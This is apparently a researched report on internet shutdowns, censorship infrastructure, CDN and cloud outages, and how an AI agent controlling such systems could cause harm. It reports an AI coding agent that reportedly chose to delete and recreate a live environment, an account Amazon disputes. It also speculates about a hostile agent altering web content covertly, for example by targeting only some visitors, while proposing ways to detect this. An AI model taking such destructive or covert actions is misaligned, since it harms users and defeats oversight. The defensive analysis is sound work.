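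The government imposed another shutdown on 28 February, as military strikes on Iran escalated. According to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), traffic began to drop sharply at about 07:00 UTC and fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. Cloudflare measures only the traffic that reaches its own network, but the monitoring group NetBlocks also put Iran's connectivity at about 1 per cent.

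In February, Iranian networks went on announcing about as many IPv4 addresses as before, and small amounts of web and DNS traffic still left the country. Routers abroad still had paths to Iran, so something on the lines must have been discarding nearly everything. Cloudflare infers that the government used aggressive filtering. It could not examine the equipment, but the inference is strong. If Iran had ordered its networks to withdraw their routes, as Facebook accidentally did with its own in 2021, the withdrawal would have shown up in the public routing data.

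The evidence for January is a little more mixed because IPv6 was withdrawn. But IPv6 had carried only about 12 per cent of the traffic from human users, and IPv4 announcements stayed fairly steady then too. Cloudflare regards the loss of IPv6 as an early indicator of the shutdown and probably not a direct cause. IPv6 may have gone first because removing it left operators with only one addressing system to filter, but this is a guess.

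Filtering also gave the government finer control than withdrawing routes would have, because a filter can apply a different rule to each subscriber and site, while a withdrawal cuts off every customer in a block of addresses from every destination abroad. Cloudflare's measurements are consistent with reports that Iran used whitelists of approved sites together with "white SIM cards", which gave selected people access that other subscribers lacked.

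Other governments have used cruder methods. Two days before Uganda's presidential election in January 2026, its communications regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access. Traffic at the exchange point where Ugandan networks meet fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, so domestic traffic nearly stopped as well. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that Sudan shut its internet down ten times in April 2026, for about three and a half hours each time, to prevent cheating in exams. A government can shut down the internet by ordering a few companies to do it. An AI without that authority would need access to the systems of each large operator, or to filtering equipment that the operators share.

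### Banks, trade and a partial return

Iran's government tried to keep some commerce going. *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026), by Filterwatch, a group that monitors Iranian internet policy, lists financial institutions and retail applications among the approved services, along with government websites, approved news outlets and some health and educational platforms. A bank on the list could in principle continue serving customers inside the country.

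It is harder to tell how well payments worked, because a transfer between two Iranian banks may not cross Cloudflare's network and so may not appear in its figures. The January shutdown also disrupted domestic networks and phone services, according to Filterwatch (2026). The Internet Society, a non-profit that tracks shutdowns, recorded that many local websites became unreachable, including those of the main news agencies. Banks commonly send login codes by text message, so a phone outage can keep customers from paying even when the bank's site works.

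The harm to trade is clearer. Iran's government has acknowledged that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks of a blackout and that direct losses ran to tens of millions of dollars a day, according to *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026), a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. The shutdown that began in February lasted about 88 days, more than four times that long. At $20 million a day, the direct losses would come to $1.76 billion. The same report describes the January disruption as only a severe slowdown, but Cloudflare measured near-zero traffic.

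President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the communications ministry to restore access on 26 May. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic rise that day to roughly 15 times the previous week's level, with 91.6 per cent of web requests coming from Tehran, but it peaked at only 40 per cent of the year's highest level. The Revolutionary Guards opposed the order, and an administrative court halted it. Ohlsen reports that traffic later climbed as high as 90 per cent of its level before the shutdown, then settled at about 59 per cent. She notes that this is close to the volume in February, between the two shutdowns, so Iran seems to have returned to an already depressed level.

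The government has also acknowledged slowing connections on purpose since then. Its spokesperson cited wartime conditions. According to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026), which summarises an Al Jazeera report, the spokesperson also cited the need to protect people and databases from cyberattacks. Slowing connections is a less conspicuous way to suppress information than a blackout, because users can easily mistake it for congestion.

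Selective access may outlast the emergency, as officials are considering a system that would let groups such as researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs keep international access during future restrictions. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) reports that Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates internet freedom, gave Iran 9 points out of 100 and says the country already has a "two-tier" internet.

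Satellite links are the main way around control of the lines because they do not use the domestic network. People have smuggled terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, into Iran, where possessing one can bring up to two years in prison. The government tries to jam the terminals and find their owners. Even so, deputy communications minister Mohammad Hafez Hakami has warned that Starlink could end Iran's ability to control cyberspace and that the government might have to cut off the electricity in the next crisis, according to Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook* (2026).

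### The Great Cannon, 2015

Iran's filters mostly kept traffic from arriving. The Great Cannon changed what arrived, and the people whose traffic it changed were mostly outside China.

On 16 March 2015, GreatFire.org, which helps people in China reach blocked websites, found that a flood of requests was hitting servers it rented. Ten days later, a similar flood hit two pages it ran on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The requests came from the browsers of people who did not know they were taking part. *China’s Great Cannon* (2015), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the cause to equipment on the lines that carry traffic into China.

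China's ordinary censorship system, the Great Firewall, sits beside the line and reads a copy of the traffic. When it detects a banned request, it sends both computers forged instructions to end the connection, but it cannot stop data already on its way. The Great Cannon sat in the line itself, so it could hold back a request and answer in the server's place.

The attack used traffic to Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose advertising and visitor-counting scripts appear on many other websites. When someone in Taiwan, for example, opened a page with a Baidu advertisement, their browser requested a script from a Baidu server in China over an unencrypted connection. The Great Cannon let about 98.25 per cent of these requests through. It dropped the rest and returned a malicious script that made the browser send requests to GreatFire's pages. The websites carrying Baidu's scripts were not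 at fault, and Baidu denied that anyone had broken into its servers.

Citizen Lab tested the Great Cannon and found that it drops requests before they reach the server. When its researchers triggered the Great Firewall, they received both the forged message and the server's real reply, but when they triggered the Great Cannon, they received only the malicious script. They then sent the same request again over the same connection, and Baidu's server answered normally. The server would have ignored the repeat if it had received the original, so the Great Cannon must have dropped the original.

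The 1.75 per cent comes from 526 altered replies to 30,000 requests sent from three addresses. The Great Cannon altered no replies to a fourth address. This low rate makes tampering hard to confirm, because a person who reloads the page will probably get the genuine script. If each request independently had a 1.75 per cent chance of getting an altered reply, an investigator would have to send about 40 requests to have a 50 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

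The low rate still produced a large attack. In a 20-hour sample of GreatFire's server logs, Citizen Lab counted 16.6 million requests from 13,183 addresses, or about 1,260 per address. Two thirds of the addresses were in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only 18 requests came from China, as one would expect if something at the border was altering traffic leaving the country.

Citizen Lab found the Great Cannon on the same links as the Great Firewall, at two Chinese internet providers. Packets from both systems also had the same unusual numbering, which suggests shared code. Citizen Lab considered this compelling evidence that the Chinese government operated the Great Cannon, while Chinese officials deflected questions about it. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to see who else could have installed equipment on both providers' international links.

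GitHub's encryption may help explain why the attackers flooded the site with traffic. GitHub used TLS for everything, so a censor could not see which page a visitor requested and therefore could not block only GreatFire's pages. China had once blocked the whole site, but lifted the block within two days after local programmers objected. Citizen Lab thinks the attackers may have hoped to force GitHub to remove the pages itself.

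*An Analysis of China's "Great Cannon"*, a technical workshop version of the study by Marczak, Weaver and colleagues, describes the system as a selective man-in-the-middle tool, which sits between two computers and can change what they send each other. Citizen Lab warned that a small configuration change would let the system's operator pick out one person's traffic and deliver malicious software to that person alone, though it had not observed such use. A targeted attack would be much harder to notice than one that floods a major website.

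### What TLS protects and what it leaves exposed

If Baidu had delivered its scripts over HTTPS, the Great Cannon could have blocked the advertisement but not replaced the script. Citizen Lab therefore urged websites to replace unencrypted HTTP quickly. Most web pages now load over HTTPS, and browsers block unencrypted scripts on encrypted pages, so the 2015 attack would have far fewer opportunities today.

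Cryptographic checks can also cause an outage without any tampering. In May 2026, Germany's domain registry, DENIC, replaced the keys it uses to sign records for names ending in ".de" and began producing invalid signatures. Resolvers that check signatures could not distinguish this mistake from tampering, so they did not return addresses for ".de" websites. Ohlsen notes that those sites became unreachable for many people around the world, although their servers were running. An AI that controlled a registry's signing system could cause the same outage without forging any addresses.

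Even when traffic is encrypted, anyone on the network path can see which two addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange. The DNS lookup before the connection often reveals the site's name. So does the first message of the TLS connection, because a server that hosts many sites needs the name to choose the right certificate. A filter can use this information to block a single newspaper or bank without reading anything its users send. A newer feature called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name in that first message, but both the browser and the website's server have to support it, and a filter can reject connections that use it.

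When a site's name is hidden and it shares a CDN's addresses with thousands of others, a censor must block all of them or none. GreatFire relied on this in 2015 by offering encrypted access through Amazon's CDN, a strategy it called "collateral freedom". The strategy depends on the censor considering it too damaging to block all the sites, but Iran's government in 2026 was willing to block nearly everything.

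TLS also fails to protect a page if an attacker obtains a valid certificate for someone else's site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from users in Iran. Browsers other than Chrome showed no warning because they accepted DigiNotar's certificates. Chrome, Google's own browser, had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google, so it displayed a warning, which a user in Iran reported. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

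Certificate authorities now publish the certificates they issue in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested. This makes a secret interception like the one in 2011 much harder to sustain, but only if someone is checking, and an attacker may still have some time before browser makers act.

### What machine learning adds

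None of this required software that could interpret content. The Great Cannon looked for requests to certain addresses and examined only the first packet of data in each connection. A whitelist requires even less analysis, because the filter does not have to identify the traffic it blocks. Machine learning is more useful when a censor wants to block a particular kind of traffic and let the rest through.

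Chinese state bodies have worked on automated classification for years. Citizen Lab describes nearly 100 patent applications by a state network-security centre with apparent ties to the Great Firewall. They cover methods for classifying websites, spotting unexpected topics on microblogs and recognising Tibetan dialects. The applications show interest in these methods but do not prove that they were used, and Citizen Lab could not determine what part the centre played in the Great Firewall or the Great Cannon.

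A classifier could also try to identify encrypted traffic from the size and timing of packets. Because most traffic is innocent, even a classifier with a low error rate can block more innocent connections than forbidden ones. If 1,000 of every million connections go to a forbidden service, a classifier that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will block 990 forbidden connections and 9,990 innocent ones. About ten of every eleven blocked connections will be mistakes. If the error rate on innocent traffic falls to 0.1 per cent, about half of the blocked connections will still be mistakes.

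Simple rules can handle this problem surprisingly well. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, found that the firewall was blocking connections that looked like random data, as traffic from some censorship-evasion tools does. It exempted traffic that resembled a common protocol or contained enough readable text. It also tested only traffic to some foreign data centres and blocked only about a quarter of the matching connections, probably to limit the damage from mistakes. A better classifier would let a censor block more of its intended targets without making more mistakes.

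Language models can judge what a text means, which keyword lists do badly. In 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples that appeared to belong to a Chinese system for flagging politically sensitive writing with a language model. The leak is good evidence that someone was building such a system, but not that it was blocking anything on a network. A model placed on a network line could not read text encrypted with TLS, so this kind of model is much more useful to the platform that publishes the text.

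Any account of what an AI agent would do with control of a national filter is conjecture. The greatest danger may be an ordinary mistake, particularly with a whitelist, which blocks every site if it is empty. An agent could produce an empty list with the kind of incomplete database query that withdrew Cloudflare's prefixes in February 2026. A hostile agent could interfere less obviously, for example by removing one bank from the list or slowing its connections during business hours. Customers would probably blame the bank, and outside observers such as Cloudflare would see little change in the country's total traffic. The bank could detect the interference by testing its own service from many subscribers' connections. Requiring a person to approve any removal from the list would also help.

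## Content delivery networks that failed or served altered code

Because TLS encryption usually ends at the CDN's servers, software there can read each request and control the response. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file crashed that software at Cloudflare, and websites around the world showed error pages. In 2024, polyfill.io, a service used by more than 100,000 websites, kept working but sent harmful code to some of their visitors. No AI agent took part in either case, although a machine-learning model used Cloudflare's faulty file.

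### Why a CDN can read and change a page

Xin, Lin and Yang explain in *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) that a website has to share its private key, or the keys for individual sessions, before a CDN can respond to visitors on its behalf. When a visitor logs in, the CDN decrypts the request, reads it and passes it to the website over a second connection.

Xin and colleagues tried made-up logins on the 50,000 most popular websites to find out how many passwords CDNs can see. Their software found 12,451 sites that used a CDN and had a login form it could fill in. A third of these sites sent the password through the CDN in readable form, as did 38 per cent of the financial sites the team could identify. At most 16.5 per cent encrypted the password in the browser first. This protects the password from a CDN employee who only reads traffic, but not from an intruder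 who can change pages, because the CDN usually delivers the page containing the encryption code.

A website that uses a CDN can still send logins straight to its own servers. *InviCloak* (2022) examined the 100 most popular websites and found that 67 used an outside CDN, and 25 of those kept logins away from it. But 54 of the 67 delivered their home page through the CDN, where an intruder could change the page and, presumably, where its login form sends passwords.

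CDNs also change pages as part of their normal work. Web Almanac's *CDN* (2025), a chapter of an annual survey of how websites are built, describes CDNs adding security instructions to the headers sent with a page and inserting scripts that identify a visitor's device.

### How much of the web the largest CDNs serve

As of August 2026, Cloudflare relayed traffic for 24.7 per cent of all websites, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare*. In December 2025, when Cloudflare's share was 20.9 per cent, its competitors Amazon CloudFront, Fastly and Akamai had 1.6, 0.9 and 0.8 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of reverse proxy services* (2025). These figures weight all websites equally, regardless of how many visitors they have, so they do not show how many people an outage would affect.

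Web Almanac counts its crawler's requests for the main file of a page. CDNs answered 35 per cent of these requests overall and 71 per cent for the 1,000 most popular sites. Cloudflare handled 58 per cent of the requests that CDNs answered, Google 21, CloudFront 7 and Fastly 5. Cloudflare therefore answered about a fifth of all the requests, close to W3Techs' figure for the same year. The crawler doesn't visit sites in proportion to their audience, so its counts don't measure traffic either.

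*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) gives much higher shares, 40.0 per cent for Cloudflare and 16.9 per cent for Amazon. These are shares of the addresses that DNS returns for the websites in the paper's sample, so a site with four addresses counts four times. Amazon's share presumably includes websites that rent its servers without using its CDN.

Cloudflare has the largest share by every method, but its lead is smaller among the busiest sites. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) puts its share at 83.9 per cent of all sites with an identifiable CDN or similar service, and 60.5 per cent of those in the top 1,000.

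### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and its customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 60 traits of the request, called features. Every five minutes a database query generates a new file of features, which goes to every server in the network to keep the model current as new kinds of bots appear.

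In a post-mortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, intended to make access rights more precise. The query that built the feature file requested the columns of a particular table without specifying which database held it. Before the change, the query returned only one set of columns. Afterward, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which more than doubled the length of its output. Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for no more than 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. The traffic software crashed because it could not handle the error.

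Visitors began to see errors at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem three minutes later, and engineers started investigating a minute after that. ThousandEyes monitors services independently of Cloudflare, and its *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025) also reports that a large share of dependent services failed within minutes.

Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network might recover or fail again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The team suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic, and worried that it was part of a recent series. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down, and this persuaded some engineers that an attacker was targeting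 both the network and the page.

At 13:05 the team reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent an older file to every server and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan to prevent a repeat, says the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but the post-mortem's timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the main repair.

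The social network X and other services became hard to reach during a Cloudflare outage, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025). Workers KV, a storage service that several other Cloudflare products need, also failed, as did most new logins to Access, which companies use to let employees into internal systems. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, stopped loading. Cloudflare used it on its own login page, so most customers who were not already logged in could not reach the dashboard to change their settings.

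Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no errors on their sites, but the software gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people. If this had been the only effect, Cloudflare might have taken much longer to notice, because the servers were correctly applying the blocking rules that site owners had set.

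The model needed fresh data every few minutes, and Cloudflare supplied it by sending files to all its servers without having a person check them or testing them on a few machines first. But the model's predictions did not cause the outage, and no AI had permission to change the network.

### Staged release of configuration

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare failed to serve 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Its engineers had hurriedly changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. As in November, the change reached the company's whole network at once.

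Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If measurements such as the error rate got worse, the system restored the old version automatically. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds. That speed is useful during an attack, but Cloudflare (2025) concluded that it is rarely necessary.

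Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work. Its *Code Orange* describes a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it if the measurements get worse. If a faulty file reached 1 per cent of traffic first and monitoring detected the errors in three minutes, as it did in November, the file would never reach the other 99 per cent. A server that cannot read a new file now keeps the last one that worked. If it has none, it lets traffic through without bot scores, since a few hours of unwanted bots do less harm than an outage.

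Cloudflare also set up backup ways for staff to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April. It wrote down its engineering rules in one place, and AI agents now check every code change against them. Possible violations go to a human reviewer. This gives AI some influence over what reaches the network, but mostly as an extra check.

The company believes the new system would have caught the November file before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, because the file caused immediate, obvious errors. However, the system automatically reverses a change only when its measurements get worse. If an intruder or an AI agent changed one paragraph of one article, the servers would keep sending normal responses at normal speed, and the change would pass every stage.

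The new stages also apply to Cloudflare's internal configuration. In December 2025, a customer's own change still took effect worldwide in seconds, and Cloudflare's announcement does not mention slowing such changes. An AI agent with a customer's login could probably alter that customer's whole website almost immediately.

### polyfill.io, 2024

A polyfill is code that gives an old browser a feature it lacks. The Financial Times originally developed polyfill.io, a service that identified each visitor's browser and returned the polyfills it needed (Willison, 2024, *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites*). To use the service, a website needed only one line in its pages, which told every visitor's browser to fetch a script from polyfill.io and run it as part of the page.

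SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Hits Over 100k Websites* reports that the Chinese CDN company Funnull took over the Polyfill project's domain and GitHub account in February 2024. Andrew Betts, who created the service but never owned its domain, publicly urged websites to remove it. According to ITPro's *Millions of sites could've been exposed*, Cloudflare engineers warned that every site using the script would be at risk if its supplier altered the code. Many sites evidently kept using it despite these warnings.

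Sansec, a Dutch company that protects online shops, revealed on 25 June that the script had become malicious. The version it decoded sent some phone users to a sports betting site through an address imitating Google Analytics. Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) describes how the code avoided attention. It ran only on certain phones and at certain hours, and did nothing if the visitor appeared to be a site administrator. When it found a service that counts visitors, it waited before acting, presumably to keep the redirected visits out of the statistics. Someone also quickly removed complaints from the project's GitHub page.

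The web developers best placed to notice the altered code were therefore unlikely to see it, because a page loaded on a desktop computer always behaved normally. A customer sent to a betting site might have blamed her phone. TechTarget reports that Sansec saw activity beginning in February, so the alterations may have gone on for about four months before the public warning. Sansec later linked the same operator to several other script-hosting domains that had spread malicious code since at least June 2023.

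TLS did not help, because the new owner controlled the real polyfill.io and could obtain a valid certificate for it.

Other companies acted within about two days of Sansec publishing its findings. Google blocked advertisements for online shops that used the script. Cloudflare began replacing the polyfill.io address with that of a safe copy in the pages it delivered. Namecheap, the domain's registrar, then suspended the domain, which cut off the script everywhere. Meanwhile, someone launched denial-of-service attacks against Sansec and BleepingComputer, the news site that first covered its research.

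Cloudflare altered code on its customers' pages in transit, which is good evidence of how much a CDN can change. This change protected visitors, but a malicious employee or agent could use the same ability to insert a harmful script.

Sansec counted more than 100,000 websites at risk. cside's *Polyfill.io supply chain attack timeline* reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 384,773 affected hosts on 2 July. Neither number measures how many people the script redirected.

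### What subresource integrity would have done

Subresource integrity lets a web developer specify the exact file a page should load from another server. The developer runs the file through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the file changes, and puts it in the page next to the file's address. The visitor's browser calculates the fingerprint of the file it receives and refuses to use the file if the two fingerprints differ. W3C's *Subresource Integrity*, the standard that defines the method, presents it as a way to verify a file's content as well as the server that sends it.

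If a page had specified a fingerprint for the polyfill script, visitors' browsers would have rejected the malicious version. Almost no site could use one, because polyfill.io tailored its code to different browsers, and a fingerprint that matched the script for one browser would have blocked harmless scripts for others. To get this protection, a site would have had to use a fixed file instead of the tailored service, or keep a copy on its own server.

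The same problem affects most scripts. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a study that crawled tens of thousands of websites daily and found that only 11 per cent of scripts kept the same address and only 3 per cent kept the same content. Some CDNs offer an address that always returns a library's latest version, so developers get security fixes without any work. *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025) points out that developers can't combine such an address with a fingerprint, because every update would fail the check.

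Web Almanac's *Security* found subresource integrity on 25.9 per cent of desktop pages and 23.6 per cent of mobile pages in 2025, each about 2.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. A page counts even if it protects only one of its scripts, so these figures overstate how much code the method covers.

A newer method checks who signed a script and allows its content to change. The supplier signs each version with a private key, and the page lists the matching public key. Chrome and Edge have supported these signatures since autumn 2025, but Firefox and Safari did not as of March 2026, according to Web Platform DX's *Signature-based resource integrity*. Signatures would suit a service like polyfill.io because its output could vary. They would not have stopped Funnull if the previous owner had handed over the signing key along with the domain, because the malicious script would then have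 carried a valid signature.

So and colleagues propose that websites check scripts for unexpected changes in properties other than their exact content, such as the network infrastructure that serves them. In their prototype, a server tests each script and has visitors' browsers block any that fail. In simulated deployments on 450 websites, this added hundreds of milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to later ones. An infrastructure check might have flagged polyfill.io after the takeover if the new owner had moved it to different infrastructure. A check that only ran the script might have missed the altered code unless the server imitated a phone at the right time of day.

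All of these methods have a weakness when the altered code comes from the website's own CDN. The CDN delivers the page that contains the fingerprint or public key, so someone who could alter a script at the CDN could also change the fingerprint to match. Subresource integrity protects a page from an outside supplier of scripts, but not from the company that delivers the page.

### Noticing an outage and noticing an alteration

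Cloudflare's automated test took three minutes to detect the November errors, while the polyfill.io script may have gone unreported for four months. This is partly because monitoring systems count the error codes that failed requests produce, but an altered page produces the same code as a correct one. To detect the alteration, someone has to know what the page should contain and compare it with what different visitors receive.

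Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack when they had made a mistake, while website owners who used polyfill.io had been attacked and saw nothing unusual. An AI agent trying to alter content unnoticed would have good reason to copy the polyfill.io attack and leave administrators, desktop computers and most visits unaffected. It could also use a language model to write a slightly different alteration for each reader, which would make comparison harder. This is conjecture, and no account of polyfill.io describes anything so elaborate.

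A publisher can make such alterations harder to hide by regularly fetching its own pages from ordinary phones and home connections in several countries and comparing them with the originals. Personalised advertisements and layouts would cause many false alarms, so comparing only the text of an article or the payment details on an invoice would be more practical. The publisher should keep the originals where the CDN cannot change them.

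### Whether to use several CDNs

A website can spread its visitors across two CDNs, or keep a second one ready in case the first fails. If each CDN is down 0.1 per cent of the time, a site that uses only one is down for nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for only about half a minute a year. Dependence on a shared service, such as a cloud company that rents servers to both CDNs or the website's own DNS service, would undo much of that benefit if the service failed.

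Switching away from a CDN can also be difficult during an outage. The owner has to change the site's DNS records, and W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as DNS server provider* (2026) found that 60 per cent of sites behind Cloudflare's CDN also used its DNS service. During the November outage, customers could change those records only if they were already logged in or had created an access token earlier. A site that wants a dependable backup therefore needs a separate DNS provider, or at least a token it has tested.

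A website owner who bypasses the CDN without a replacement also loses its protection. Xin and colleagues note that bypassing it reveals the address of the website's own server, which is usually less able to withstand a denial-of-service attack than a CDN. It also removes the filter for malicious requests. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had improvised, including who had approved emergency DNS changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

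To run two CDNs properly, a site must pay for both, keep their security rules consistent, and let a second company read and change its pages. If each CDN has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an intruder alter what it delivers, the chance that at least one does so is almost 2 per cent, although the intruder would reach only the visitors whom that CDN serves. A second CDN therefore makes an outage much less likely but raises the chance that some visitors receive altered pages.

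For a small shop, a few hours offline will often cost less than a second CDN. A bank or a large news publisher has more reason to pay for one, particularly if it keeps logins on its own well-defended servers so that neither CDN sees passwords. It could also easily check for tampering by requesting the same page through both CDNs and comparing the results.

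## Automation and an AI agent at Amazon's cloud, October and December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, rents out servers and databases that many websites depend on, and has about a third of the market. In late 2025 it had two outages in which software deleted something that a live service needed. In October, an ordinary program emptied a database's address record, and the damage spread to banks, airlines and government websites. In December, an AI agent reportedly deleted the environment of a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. The December outage was far smaller than the October one, although they lasted almost the same amount of time.

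### How an empty address record spread, 20 October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the main one, us-east-1, is in Northern Virginia. Customers and many other AWS services there use a database service called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB's address through DNS.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automation keeps those addresses current. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which point to load balancers, the machines that spread requests among servers. A program called the Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists which ones should answer at each address. A second program, the Enactor, copies the plan into DNS. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so the others could carry on if one failed.

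The three copies made the system more resilient but also made a race condition possible, which is an error that occurs only when programs act in an unlucky order. If the older of two plans is number 100 and the newer is 110 (the numbers are only for illustration), the fault developed like this:

1. The first Enactor checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force, which it was, and began applying it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
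2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 110 to every address.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than 110. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced plan 110 with plan 100. It did not repeat its earlier check, which was now out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was so old. Plan 100 was now in force, so the deletion removed every address from the record.

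The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 06:48 UTC. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes, and by 08:15 had repaired some internal tools they needed for the rest of the work. They restored the records at 09:25, and customers could connect again by 09:40, as stored copies of the empty record expired. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use those in the meantime, though the copies fell out of sync with the data in Virginia.

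By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and those checks depend on DynamoDB. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine whose lease had expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management software at 11:14, and by 12:28 every machine had a lease.

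New servers could now start, but many had no working network connection because another program had a backlog of network settings to send out. Load balancers use health checks to take broken machines out of service. These checks failed on new servers that were still waiting for their settings, so the load balancers removed healthy equipment and put it back when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the checks, and an automatic safety feature responded by removing still more capacity. Engineers turned that feature off at 16:36.

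The last times at which AWS recorded trouble, converted to UTC, show how unevenly its services recovered:

| Service | What customers experienced | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Console sign-in | Could not log in to manage their systems | 08:25 |
| DynamoDB | Could not open new connections | 09:40 |
| Amazon Connect (call centres) | Busy tones, failed calls and silent lines | 20:20 |
| EC2 | Could not start new servers, or could not connect to them | 20:50 |
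| Network Load Balancer | Connection errors | 21:09 |
| Lambda (runs short programs on demand) | Errors and delays | 21:15 |
| Redshift (data analysis) | Some clusters unavailable | 11:05 the next day |

AWS says the event ended at 21:20, 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. Engineers had restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, so more than four fifths of the outage came after they had fixed the original fault. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this kind of propagation from a common-mode failure.

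The outage also affected systems outside the region. Customers who used certain kinds of login could not sign in to manage systems elsewhere in the world. Redshift users in every region had trouble using one type of credential because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a service that supplies account information then returned incorrect data, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had set up the website to bypass that service if it failed to respond properly, but not if it returned incorrect data in a valid format.

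The fault began at 07:48 British time on a Monday. Lloyds Banking Group confirmed that the outage affected some of its services and asked customers to be patient, according to Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage. Users also reported problems with GOV.UK, the British government's website, and with HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. There were other reports of problems at the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and *The New York Times*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said many users could not reach it, and some airline passengers could not find their bookings. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

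Many of these reports came from Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, so they show that people had trouble but not how many payments failed or why a fault in Virginia affected a British bank. The bank or one of its suppliers may have kept systems in Virginia or relied on a login service that did.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 DynamoDB fault in the same part of the United States that also disrupted other services, so AWS already had reason to know how much depended on DynamoDB. By 2025, far more outside organisations relied on those services, which is one reason financial regulators have been writing rules for banks' critical suppliers.

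After the October 2025 outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer's health checks can remove, and to test how EC2 recovers its leases. The limit on health checks resembles the circuit breaker that Cloudflare planned after its prefix withdrawals in February 2026.

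### The Kiro incident, December 2025

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the system ran.

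Amazon quickly published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, one of two in mainland China. Storage, databases and computing kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

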